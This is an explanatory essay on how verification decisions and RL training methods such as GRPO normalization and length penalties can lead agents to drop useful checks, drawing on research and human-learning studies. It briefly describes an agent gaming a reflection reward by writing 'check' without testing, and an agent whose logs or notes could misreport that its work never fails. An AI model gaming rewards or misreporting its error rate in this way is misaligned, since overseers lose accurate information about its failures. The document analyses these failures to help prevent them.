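The same chapter shows that, when the number of steps is limited, the myopic rule is optimal if an agent that would stop under it at one stage would also stop at every later stage, whatever it observed. The example without the engineer meets this condition because each pass makes the next test less valuable. Adding the engineer violates it, because an agent following the myopic rule would skip the first test but would run a second if the first had been run and passed.

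Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) prove in *Selecting Computations* that whenever the myopic rule, which counts only the benefit of the next computation, recommends another computation, the optimal rule does too. They explain that the myopic rule tends to stop too early because it often takes more than one computation to change a decision. An agent with accurate probabilities can therefore trust a myopic calculation that favours checking, but should be more careful with one that favours stopping.

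### Thinking as a costly check

An agent can also check its work by thinking, such as by rereading an edit or working through what would happen if the database were slow. This uses computing time and delays the user. The study of how to allocate such effort is called metareasoning. Hay and colleagues trace the idea to 1968, when James Matheson drew on Howard's theory of information value and I. J. Good proposed using the idea to control search in chess.

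Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the theory around 1990. *Learning to select computations* (2017) summarizes their central quantity, the value of computation, as the expected improvement in the decision from doing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. When no computation has positive value, the agent should stop computing and act. The recursive equation is the same as before, with computations in place of tests.

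An agent that thinks hardest about whatever is most uncertain can waste effort. Tuisov shows that when the task is to choose an action, the most informative computation can have an arbitrarily small fraction of the value of the best one. For example, an agent may be very unsure which of two settings is faster when the difference is a millisecond that no user would notice. If the final task is instead to state probabilities, and they are scored by a standard rule called log loss, the information a single computation provides is exactly its myopic value.

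Hay and colleagues also show that an optimal agent does, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the utility each one uses up. For an edit with a 2% error probability and stakes of 100, perfect information is worth 2 units, so if each check uses up 1 unit, the agent should average no more than two checks. It may still spend more on a particular decision than the decision is worth if the results keep cancelling out, because what it has already spent is gone and one more check may still be worthwhile.

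Deciding whether to think more also takes thinking, and the agent could ask whether that is worthwhile too. Tuisov notes that solving the recursive equation is generally as hard as solving the original problem. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) adds that the effort needed to choose one computation optimally could go into many computations chosen less carefully, which often gives better results.

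In practice, an agent can avoid this regress by using a rule that takes little computation, even if the rule is imperfect. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used the myopic assumption to control search in Othello. They called the assumption "untenable in general", but their program soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions the same way, while examining significantly fewer positions. In the configuration example without the engineer, the optimal rule is also simple. The agent tests again while the error probability exceeds 1/(0.9 × stakes).

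### When to trust a cheap check

Many AI systems have a fast, unreliable check and a slow, reliable one. For example, a second model may score an answer in seconds, while a human expert takes an hour to check it. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) calls these weak and strong verification. The weak verifier gives each answer a score *w* between 0 and 1, and the strong verifier determines whether the answer is correct. After seeing the score, the system can accept the answer, reject it, or run the strong check and follow the result.

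Suppose first that the weak score is calibrated, so that 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. Let the strong check cost 1 unit, accepting a wrong answer cost *A*, and rejecting a right one cost *B*. The three options then have these expected costs:

- accept: *A* × (1 − *w*)
- reject: *B* × *w*
- run the strong check: 1

The best policy accepts the answer, rejects it, or sends it to the strong verifier, whichever has the lowest expected loss. This produces two thresholds. Suppose accepting a wrong answer is 50 times as bad as running the strong verifier (*A* = 50), and rejecting a correct one is 4 times as bad (*B* = 4). The system should then reject answers that score below 0.25, accept those above 0.98, and send the rest to the strong verifier. Wald's test also has two thresholds, but between them it takes another noisy measurement, while this policy runs one decisive check.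 The upper threshold is the same as in the one-check rule for a perfect test. If mistakes do little enough harm, the middle region disappears and the system never uses the strong verifier.

Calibration alone does not make a weak verifier useful. A verifier that gave every configuration edit a score of 0.98 would be perfectly calibrated if 2% of edits were wrong, but it couldn't distinguish risky database changes from safe changes to log messages. A useful score also needs sharpness, meaning it is often close to 0 or 1. Sharper scores let the system safely skip the strong check more often.

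Real scores may be badly calibrated, and the mix of tasks may change. Kiyani and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, that learns the thresholds as it goes. The operator sets two targets: *α*, the share of wrong answers that the system may accept without a strong check, and *β*, the share of right answers that it may reject without one. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

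1. Get the weak score for the next answer.
2. If the score falls between the thresholds, run the strong check. If it falls outside them, usually accept or reject the answer at once, but run the strong check anyway with a small probability.
3. If a strong check finds that the answer is wrong, adjust the accept threshold. Raise it if the answer scored above it, and otherwise lower it slightly. The sizes of these steps balance when a share *α* of wrong answers score above the threshold.
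4. If a strong check finds that the answer is right, adjust the reject threshold in the same way, using *β*.

Without the random checks in step 2, the system would never learn whether the answers it accepted immediately were wrong, and could go on accepting bad work indefinitely. Since it checks only a few of these answers, it gives each checked answer more weight. If an answer had a 10% chance of a strong check and was checked, it moves the threshold ten times as far as it would if the check had been certain.

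Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both error rates exceed their targets by at most a margin that shrinks as evidence accumulates. The proof needs no assumptions about the tasks, the model or the quality of the weak verifier. But the margin for accepted errors shrinks slowly with the number of wrong answers that have come up. With random checks on 10% of clear-cut cases, a step size of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the margin is about 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers and 3 points after 100,000. If 2% of edits are wrong, it would take 5 million edits to produce 100,000 wrong ones. The guarantee is therefore weak when errors are rare, although the algorithm may do much better in practice.

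It did better in the experiments, where errors were more common. Kiyani and colleagues tested it on competition mathematics and small Sudoku puzzles, using two 2024 models, GPT-4o-mini to propose answers and DeepSeek-Chat to score them. With both targets at 5%, the final error rates in mathematics were between 4.3% and 5.3%. In Sudoku, GPT-4o-mini filled in one digit at a time, and a program could compare each digit with the solution.

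| Sudoku method | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Selective, both targets 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Selective, both targets 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Selective, both targets 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Selective, both targets 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 |
| Weak check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With targets of 5%, the system ran 61% fewer strong checks than the system that checked every move, and the share of puzzles it solved was only 2.1 percentage points lower. Savings were smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the system got 60% right with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% right with 2.8 checks. Much of the difference is explained by the sharpness of the weak scores, meaning how far they are from 0.5, the point of greatest doubt. The average distance was 0.47 on the easiest mathematics problems and only 0.36 on the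 hardest.

These tests were favourable in one respect, because the strong verifiers had the correct answers to compare against. An engineer reviewing a configuration change has no answer key and will sometimes be wrong.

The algorithm also uses only the weak score, so, as Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge, its guarantees hold only on average across all decisions. It could meet a 5% target even if most of the errors it accepted affected a hospital's appointment system rather than a hobbyist's photo page. An operator could give high-stakes work its own target and thresholds, but the algorithm would then have to learn those thresholds from the errors in that work alone.

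## How can training on outcomes remove checks?

Training on outcomes makes an agent more likely to run a check if rollouts with the check score higher, on average, than rollouts without it. In the simplest case this reproduces the one-check rule, with the training score in place of the user's interests. But a popular training method distorts this comparison and can teach an agent to drop a check even when checking earns the higher average score.

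### What one update does

Suppose an agent reaches a point where it runs a test with probability *q* and otherwise skips it. A basic policy-gradient update makes the choice in each rollout more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. If we measure the tendency to check by its log-odds, the average update is proportional to:

*q* × (1 − *q*) × (average reward with the check − average reward without it)

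Suppose success earns a reward of 1, failure earns 0, and the agent fixes any error the test exposes. If the work is wrong with probability *p*, the test catches an error with probability *d*, and training deducts *c* for running the test, then running it changes the average reward by *p* × *d* − *c*. This is the one-check rule with the stakes fixed at 1. For the configuration edits, with a 2% error rate and a test that catches 90% of errors, training favours the test only if *c* is less than 0.018, whatever the real stakes.

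The factor *q* × (1 − *q*) affects the speed of learning. It is about 25 times smaller when the agent checks in 1% of rollouts than when it checks in half of them. An agent that has nearly stopped checking will therefore be slow to start again, even if its tasks change and the check becomes worthwhile.

*Cliff* (2026) derives a similar condition for answer length. Group-based training lengthens answers only when the correct rollouts in a group are longer than the incorrect ones. Small samples can make checking look harmful, because an agent may check most when it is already in trouble. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026), for example, found excessive reflection in incorrect solutions. Over many rollouts, training compares checking with skipping from the same position, so the effect of the earlier trouble cancels out, but it may not over just a few.

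### Where a check loses reward

Developers often penalize effort. They may deduct some of the reward for each tool call, or discount the reward for a success slightly for each step it takes. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a check that takes ten steps lowers the reward for a success by about 10%. *TAR* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a flat penalty in MMSearch-R1, which trains agents that answer questions about images. By default, MMSearch-R1 takes 10% off the reward for any correct answer that used a search.

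Length penalties apply to the text a model writes, including text in which it rereads its own work. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, sort these penalties into several families. Some compare an answer's length with that of other attempts at the same problem, some set a length budget, and some give a bonus for staying under a target. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* penalizes reflection itself, by an amount that varies with the problem's complexity, and adds a length penalty.

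Checking can also reduce reward when the developer does not penalize it. If a rollout has a time or length limit, checking uses up time or tokens (words or parts of words) that the agent may need to finish. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, examined answers that a small reasoning model failed to complete within 8,192 tokens. On average across four sets of mathematics problems, 23% of these unfinished answers already contained the right result. In those cases, the model kept checking until it reached the limit, so it scored zero.

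Such limits reduce accuracy most on difficult tasks. Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with an 8,192-token cap on its answers. Before training, more than 75% of its answers to problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, were longer than the cap, compared with 15% of its answers to an easier set. After training, its answers were 71% shorter on average, and accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points overall but by 4.1 points on AIME. With a 4,096-token cap, accuracy on AIME fell by 9.7 points.

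Checking can also ruin a correct answer. *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026) describes "Right-to-Wrong" failures, in which a model reaches the correct solution, keeps checking, and then replaces it with a wrong one. An agent makes the same mistake when it misreads a test result and breaks a working configuration file by trying to fix it. In the one-check rule, this is a false alarm that loses the entire reward.

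### When checking is free but useless

If a check neither raises nor lowers the average reward, training does not systematically remove it. The agent may still lose the habit by chance, as a small population of animals can lose a neutral trait. In one batch, the rollouts that skip the check may happen to do better for unrelated reasons, and the next batch then starts from a policy that checks slightly less often. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues) models training as competition between modes of reasoning and finds a similar neutral state when the grader's verdicts carry no information about correctness.

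But agents trained with no penalty for tool use often learn to use tools more. Xu and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model searched on 64% of questions before reinforcement learning and on 99% after training on correctness alone. *RoRecomp* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that outcome training raised the average number of tool calls per question from 1.9 to 6.2. A variant that concentrated on short successes and long failures used 3.3 calls and answered slightly better, so many of the extra calls were probably unnecessary. These figures don't measure verification alone, because searching often supplies a fact the model lacks, but they are evidence against the claim that outcome rewards always remove optional steps.

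### How division by the spread can reverse the lesson

DeepSeek's group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares several attempts at the same task. It divides each attempt's difference from the group's average reward by the group's standard deviation, or spread. This puts every group on a similar scale but discards information about how large the reward differences were.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes that with two rollouts, dividing by the spread of rewards preserves which one scored higher but not by how much. Suppose one rollout includes a perfect check, at a small penalty to its reward, and the other skips it. If both succeed, the checked rollout gets −1 and the unchecked one gets +1, however small the penalty. If the unchecked rollout fails, the signs reverse. Training therefore favours the check only if unchecked work fails more than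 half the time.

Larger groups reduce this distortion but don't remove it. The following example is derived from the GRPO formula, not from an experiment. Eight rollouts attempt the same task. Four run a perfect check that lowers their reward by 0.01, so they always earn 0.99. The other four skip it, and each independently has a 2% chance of failing, so they earn 0.98 on average. Checking therefore earns 0.01 more on average.

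In about 92% of groups (0.98 to the fourth power), none of the four unchecked rollouts fails. Each of them then gets a reward of 1, and each of the four checked rollouts gets 0.99, so the mean is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.005. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each checked rollout an advantage of −1 and each unchecked rollout an advantage of +1.

When one unchecked rollout fails, the mean reward drops to 0.87 and the standard deviation rises to about 0.33. Each checked rollout scores 0.12 above the mean, which gives it an advantage of only 0.36. The three unchecked rollouts that succeed get 0.40 each, and the one that fails gets −2.65.

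| Failures among the four unchecked rollouts | Share of groups | Checkers' advantage with division | Checkers' advantage without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | −1.00 | −0.005 |
| One | 7.5% | +0.36 | +0.120 |
| Two or more | 0.2% | +0.57 | +0.247 |
| Average over all groups | | −0.89 | +0.005 |

With the division, the average update pushes strongly towards skipping. Without it, the average update favours checking by the correct amount, which is half of the 0.01 difference because the mean lies halfway between the two policies. The division reverses the sign because it multiplies differences by 200 in groups without a failure, but by only 3 in groups with one.

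The check raises average reward once the error rate exceeds 1%, but the divided update favours the check only once the error rate reaches about 25%.

Penalizing failures more heavily in the grader would hardly help. If a failure scored −100 instead of 0, the checkers' advantage in one-failure groups would rise only from 0.36 to 0.38, and the average would stay at −0.89. Without the division, the average would rise from 0.005 to about 1. Training could therefore still remove the test even if a developer heavily penalized outages to protect the hospital.

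The derivation assumes that the rollouts differ only in whether they run the check, and that half of them run it. The even split isn't essential, since at a 2% error rate the average update favours skipping for every mix of checked and unchecked rollouts in a group of eight. A moderately larger group wouldn't solve the problem either. With 64 rollouts, half of them unchecked, 52% of groups still contain no failure and the average update still favours skipping.

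A more important assumption is that the small constant programs add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero is much smaller than 0.005. If the penalty for checking were less than about a fifteenth of that constant, the constant would make up most of the divisor in all-success groups, and the update would favour checking.

The reversal requires both group normalization and a reward penalty for checking. Without the penalty, all-success groups would produce no update and the remaining groups would favour checking. The division would then make the average push towards checking about three times as strong.

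### Evidence on the normalization bias

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified two biases in GRPO. Dividing by the spread of rewards gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always answered correctly or nearly always answered wrongly. Dividing each rollout's contribution by its length gives short correct answers larger updates per token than long ones, which may discourage checks even when the reward doesn't penalise them. Among wrong answers, the same division favours length. Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions, and in their experiments it stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer.

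*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) quantifies the first bias for large groups with pass-or-fail rewards. Dr. GRPO maximizes the success rate, *p*, while GRPO maximizes 2 × arcsin(√*p*). GRPO therefore weights a small improvement in *p* by 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is about 7.1 for a task with a 98% success rate and 2 at 50%. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes the same pattern in failures, which get larger negative advantages as they become rarer. This extra weight on rare errors would be welcome if groups in which every attempt succeeds did not also amplify the penalty for checking.

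Chang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both derive that amplification. In a group where every rollout is correct, let *z* be 1 for a rollout that paid the price and 0 for one that didn't, *β* the size of the price, and *ε* the stabilizing constant. Xu and colleagues' result is:

advantage = −(*z* − mean of *z*) / (spread of *z* + *ε*/*β*)

When *β* is much larger than *ε*, the last term is close to zero, so halving the penalty changes almost nothing. The paper's experiments with MMSearch-R1 fit this prediction.

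| Discount on correct answers that used a search | Questions on which the agent searched | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 53.3% |
| 5% | 42.9% | 50.5% |
| 10% | 44.9% | 50.5% |
| 30% | 41.0% | 50.1% |

A sixfold increase in the discount barely changed how often the agent searched. This could also happen if searching were either essential or useless, because the agent would then make the same choice at any moderate discount. Another comparison by Xu and colleagues makes that explanation less likely. On 1,441 questions, an agent trained with their method searched and the MMSearch-R1 agent did not. The agent that searched was right 58.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the MMSearch-R1 agent. At a 10% discount, a search has to raise accuracy by about 5.9 points to be worthwhile, so the 6.7-point gain was roughly enough. At a 5% discount, which left the search rate almost the same,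 the threshold would be only 2.9 points. The MMSearch-R1 agent therefore seems to have skipped searches that would have raised its training score, though each result comes from a single training run.

Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, make the seemingly opposite complaint that a mild penalty on tool use has no effect. They consider groups that contain both successes and failures, where the spread comes mostly from accuracy and dividing by it shrinks the penalty. The one-failure groups above show this too, since checkers and successful skippers differ by only 0.03, compared with 2 in all-success groups. A penalty may therefore do little early in training, when failures are common, and then quickly eliminate checks once the agent becomes reliable.

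Other evidence suggests that the distortion is not always decisive. Chang and colleagues compared two penalties for redundant checking under GRPO. The smaller one gave 4.0% higher accuracy and a 4.4% smaller reduction in length, so the size of the penalty mattered, presumably because many groups were mixed. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested four variants of normalization for a model with about a billion parameters trained on grade-school mathematics, and average accuracy ranged only from 49.7% to 53.7%. That experiment measured accuracy rather than checking, so it is weak evidence against the sign reversal.

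### Repairing the comparison

Dropping the division is the most direct fix, and some developers already do so for related reasons. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that the division makes models overconfident when they predict chance events, and *AlphaBet* (2026) leaves it out when training forecasting agents. But the division also steadies training. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO reduces bias but makes updates noisier. In *GDPO* (2026), a small tool-calling model trained without the division got the required output format right 0% of the time, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO and 81% when the trainers normalized each reward separately.

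Another option is to divide by the spread of the whole batch. All groups then share one divisor, so the average update in the eight-rollout example keeps the correct sign. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DLER* on a 7-billion-parameter model that earned no reward for answers over a length limit. Under GRPO, accuracy on AIME problems kept falling as answers got shorter. With batch-wise division, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about 3% higher for roughly the same length.

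Liu, Dong and colleagues also discarded groups in which every rollout earned the same reward. Chang and colleagues used DAPO, a training method that keeps only groups containing both correct and incorrect answers. In the eight-rollout example, this would remove the 92% of groups that favour skipping, but it would create the opposite error. Every remaining group contains an unchecked failure, so training would favour any check with a reward penalty below 0.25, even if unchecked work failed only once in 10,000 attempts. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves the related result that training overestimates the advantage of correct answers on very easy tasks when it excludes uniform groups.

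Yan and colleagues compute separate advantages for accuracy and efficiency, and compare efficiency only among correct rollouts. Their agent's rate of tool use was 2%, compared with 98% under standard GRPO, and its accuracy rose. Most of the tool calls evidently weren't needed for their visual questions. In the eight-rollout example, however, their method would still remove a worthwhile check unless efficiency had less than about 3% of the weight given to accuracy. The method stops incorrect rollouts from getting credit for being quick, but when every rollout in a group is correct, it still turns a tiny difference in efficiency into a full-sized advantage.

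Xu and colleagues instead try to penalize only searches that didn't matter. They delete the reasoning and search results that led to the model's final answer, then measure how much less likely that answer becomes. If the probability hardly changes, they penalize the search. The trained 9-billion-parameter agent searched on 79% of questions rather than 99%, with accuracy within 0.1 points.

This approach works better for searches that supply missing facts than for checks that confirm existing work. A passing test doesn't change the answer, so the method would probably count it as redundant, even though the same test might have exposed an error another time. Xu and colleagues report one failure of this kind. When asked about an equation in a picture, their agent skipped the image search and read the wrong row, while the agent trained on correctness alone searched and answered correctly.

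### What length penalties do to self-checking

A length penalty lowers the reward equally for a useful check and an equally long digression. Much of what it removes is probably waste. Chang and colleagues found that a small model's first complete answer matched its final answer about 96% of the time, regardless of problem difficulty. Roughly 40% of the model's reasoning came after that first answer and consisted mostly of repeated verification. By the one-check rule, checks that change the answer so rarely have very little value, even if each takes little compute.

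The penalty becomes a problem when it continues after the waste is gone. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) found that shorter answers were more often correct early in training, so cutting was safe. This correlation weakened as training continued, and the model shifted from removing redundancy towards thinking too little. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar pattern in tool use, where the number of calls fell quickly under an efficiency reward and accuracy sometimes fell too.

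When training scores each answer against others in its group, a mild penalty can actively discourage correct answers. In a worked example from *DRPO* (2025), adding a length penalty changes the advantage of a long correct answer from 1 to −0.17. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) explains why this is hard to avoid when, say, 15 of 16 answers in a group are correct. The group's advantages must sum to zero, so some correct answers of above-average length may have to receive negative ones.

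Studies that counted self-checks found different results after training. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, giving priority to its shortest correct and longest incorrect answers, and self-verification steps fell by 88.6%. Liu, Zhou and colleagues found that verification stayed stable after their training, while backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning, fell from over 30% to just above 10%.

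The difference may come from the rewards. Liu, Zhou and colleagues gave a fixed bonus to correct answers below a target length, which they adjusted to the problem's difficulty. Under that scheme, a check doesn't reduce the reward if the answer stays within the target, whereas favouring the shortest correct answers discourages every check. The two studies also used different training data and may have counted verification differently, so comparing them can't establish whether the rewards caused the difference.

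Some developers add a reward to protect reflection. *REA-RL* (2025) penalizes answers in which words such as "wait" and "check" are unusually rare, because its length reward would otherwise favour short answers with no reflection. A model can satisfy that rule by writing the words without testing anything.

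## Why do rare failures teach the agent so little?

A training method may have few failures to learn from, even when it compares checking and skipping without the distortion that group normalisation can add. A reliable agent may run a check many times before the check helps, even if the reward exactly reflects the users' losses.

Suppose an agent gets 0.1% of its tasks wrong, a test that uses 1 unit catches 90% of the errors, and catching an error saves 2,000 units. The test saves 1.8 units per task on average, so the agent should run it. But about 41% of the time, 1,000 tests in a row will catch nothing, and the test will look like a waste of 1,000 units.

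### What a clean record shows

If the agent fails 0.1% of the time when it skips the test, there is a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) that 1,000 rollouts contain no failure. The "rule of three" gives an upper limit on the error rate after a clean record. After *n* independent tasks without an error, the 95% upper limit is about 3/*n*, or 0.3% for 1,000 tasks. The rule works because an agent with error rate *p* completes all *n* tasks without an error with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small and falls to 5% when *np* is about 3.

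That limit is often too high to justify dropping a check. With stakes of 1,000, the test above breaks even at an error rate of about 0.11%, so the agent would need about 2,700 clean tasks to bring the limit below that rate. Those tasks must also resemble the ones it will face later.

Training has to detect the difference in reward between checked and unchecked rollouts. If a perfect check carries no penalty and prevents failures in 0.1% of rollouts, it takes about 4,000 unchecked rollouts for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error (the typical size of chance variation). If a penalty for checking cancels half the benefit, it takes about 16,000. A large training run can supply that many rollouts for one kind of task, but perhaps not for each of several hundred kinds.

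Rare failures are also hard for researchers to measure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that observing even one can take an impractical number of runs, although a one-in-a-billion failure could still happen often if a billion people use agents continuously. Its method alters the model's weights to make the failure more common, then corrects the estimate for that change. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do not change the model, but devote more of their sampling to partly written outputs that seem to be heading for a failure. These methods help developers estimate how often an agent fails, but in ordinary training the only failures an agent learns from are those that happen to occur in its rollouts.

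### Failures without a comparison

An agent that has stopped checking still fails in training, and it may learn from the low scores to avoid the error itself. But it can't learn that a test would have caught the error, because it didn't run the test in any rollout.

As checking becomes rarer, the agent gradually loses chances to compare checked rollouts with unchecked failures. Suppose it attempts each task in a group of eight rollouts, with a 0.1% error rate and a perfect check. If it checks in half of its rollouts, about 1 group in 250 contains both a checked rollout and an unchecked failure. If it checks in 1% of them, about 1 group in 1,900 does. In practice, failures probably cluster on a few difficult tasks, which would make such groups rarer but more informative.

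Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group teaches something while missing a rare kind of success. Let *μ* be the success rate, *τ* the probability of the rare success, and *N* the number of rollouts in the group. The group produces an update but misses the rare success with probability

(1 − *τ*)^*N* − (*μ* − *τ*)^*N* − (1 − *μ*)^*N*

The first term is the chance that a group doesn't contain the rare success. The other two remove groups with uniform rewards, which produce no update. Suppose 90% of rollouts succeed, and 2% of all rollouts succeed after running a check. The probability is 18% for groups of 2, 49% for groups of 8, 59% for groups of 16 and 27% for groups of 64. In those groups, training reinforces unchecked successes and can make the check less likely. A fair update makes up for this on average when a check appears, but a short training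 run may contain too few groups with a check.

To address this, Plyusov and colleagues give less weight to groups with high success rates. With groups of eight, this raised the share of mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter model could solve at least once in 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%. It might work less well for preserving checks, because it also gives less weight to groups with a single failure, which contain most of the evidence that checking helps a reliable agent.

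*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence on learning a rare action. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles. In one puzzle, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After the key has failed twice, the best choice is to switch to the hammer. The researchers varied how often the models had seen players make this switch, then trained them on outcomes, without dividing by the spread of rewards.

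When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 relevant decisions, models learned it in 9 of 10 runs with small groups. When it appeared in at most 1 of 232, they learned it in none of 90 runs, and training cut the small probability they had given it by between a quarter and a half. The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. The chance of learning the switch was 10% with about 10 such groups, 50% with 35, and 90% with 80.

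The threshold of 35 informative groups is specific to these puzzles, which test switching tools rather than checking. If learning to check took a similar number, the agent with a 0.1% error rate would need about 70,000 rollouts if it checked half the time, and about 520,000 if it checked 1% of the time. An agent can still learn a rare action with more training. With four to eight times the original budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in 1 of 232 decisions.

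*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) suggests that training may also reinforce an easier strategy instead of the desired behaviour, such as asking fewer questions. It describes a model that chose the action meant for high-risk cases in 21% of its attempts, after its developers had removed 70% of the high-risk training examples. Neither of the two training methods tested made the model handle these cases reliably.

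### When nobody grades the work

Deployed agents often have no grader, so an agent that skips a test may lose its only measure of how often it is wrong. If an agent makes 1,000 configuration edits with a 2% error rate, a test that detects 90% of errors catches about 18. If a database upgrade then raises the error rate to 9%, the test catches about 81 errors per 1,000 edits, and the operator can see that something has changed. An agent that doesn't test has the same clean log before and after the upgrade. Users may eventually complain, but they do so late and only about errors they notice.

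Professional inspectors have the same difficulty. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who look for fake identity documents, points out that nobody could give them feedback on each decision at work, because a human screener would be unnecessary if someone already knew the right answer.

Most deployed agents don't update their weights after each task, so a clean log doesn't immediately make them more careless. The danger is that developers will use such logs to decide which tests are unnecessary, or to train the next version. An agent that keeps notes between sessions could also record that its edits never fail, even though it has stopped checking them.

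### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, describe a bias in any process that repeats what has worked. A learner who overestimates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake, but one who underestimates it stops choosing it and never finds out. They call this the "hot stove effect," after Mark Twain's observation that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will avoid all stoves afterward, even cold ones.

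A check is especially prone to this because it usually results in a small loss. With a 2% error rate, stakes of 100 and the same test, an agent's average net gain is 0.8 units per test. If the agent tries the test 50 times and keeps it only if those trials produce a net gain, there is a 40% chance that the test catches nothing and the agent drops it for good. With only 20 trials, the chance is 70%. The opposite mistake corrects itself, because an agent that keeps a useless test after a lucky catch will keep seeing how rarely it helps.

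Training usually makes a check less likely rather than eliminating it at once. Denrell shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even when a bad impression only reduces sampling. If training penalises tests, a few batches without failures will reduce checking, and later batches will contain fewer checked rollouts that could correct the mistake.

Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning weakens the effect, but also makes learners stay longer with options that really are bad. Developers can slow learning by making each update smaller. This may keep an agent from dropping a check after early bad luck, but it could also make a dropped check harder to relearn, since Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that runs with a lower learning rate needed two to three times as many successful groups to learn the rare switch.

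### How people learn about rare losses

People make similar mistakes when they learn probabilities from experience. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students choices between pairs of options. Half read the payoffs and probabilities. The others pressed buttons to sample outcomes as often as they liked before making one choice for real money.

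One choice closely resembles deciding whether to run a check. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points, which corresponds to checking, or a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better on average, and 64% of the students who read the probabilities chose it, compared with 28% of those who learned by sampling outcomes. All 12 samplers who had seen the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

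Small samples explain much of this. The median student drew only 15 outcomes per problem, and across all problems 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. Recent draws also had more influence. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of choices, while the first half predicted 59%. Researchers disagree about whether anything else is involved. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) argues that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error can explain.

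More experience doesn't necessarily help if people see only the results of what they choose. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, had 42 students choose 400 times between a guaranteed 3 points and a 10% chance of 32. The risky option was worth more on average, but they chose it only 22% of the time. Fujikawa attributes this to both reliance on small samples and the hot stove effect. This mistake lost them few points, however, because the risky option was worth only 0.2 points more per choice.

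The sampling problem applies to any learner, including a trained agent. Training can combine results from hundreds of thousands of rollouts, so the human sample sizes don't apply there. They are more relevant to an agent that judges a test from a dozen runs in the current session. Such an agent could avoid the problem if its instructions stated the error rate and it used that figure, as the students who read the probabilities did.

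### Looking for what is rarely there

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching images similar to baggage scans missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) replicated this with 20 adults who looked for tools among other objects. Half of the participants could press a key to correct their previous answer.

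| Images containing a target | Targets missed, no corrections | Targets missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Many people had evidently noticed the target just after pressing the wrong key, an error with no obvious equivalent in a trained agent. But haste is probably not the whole explanation even for people. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe studied experts who read mammograms. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that these experts missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work but 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common. Fleck and Mitroff, however, cite an earlier radiology study that found no significant effect. In a mobile game about baggage screening, players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those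 that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much stronger evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects. Rarity had no reliable effect on people's ability to distinguish targets from other objects.

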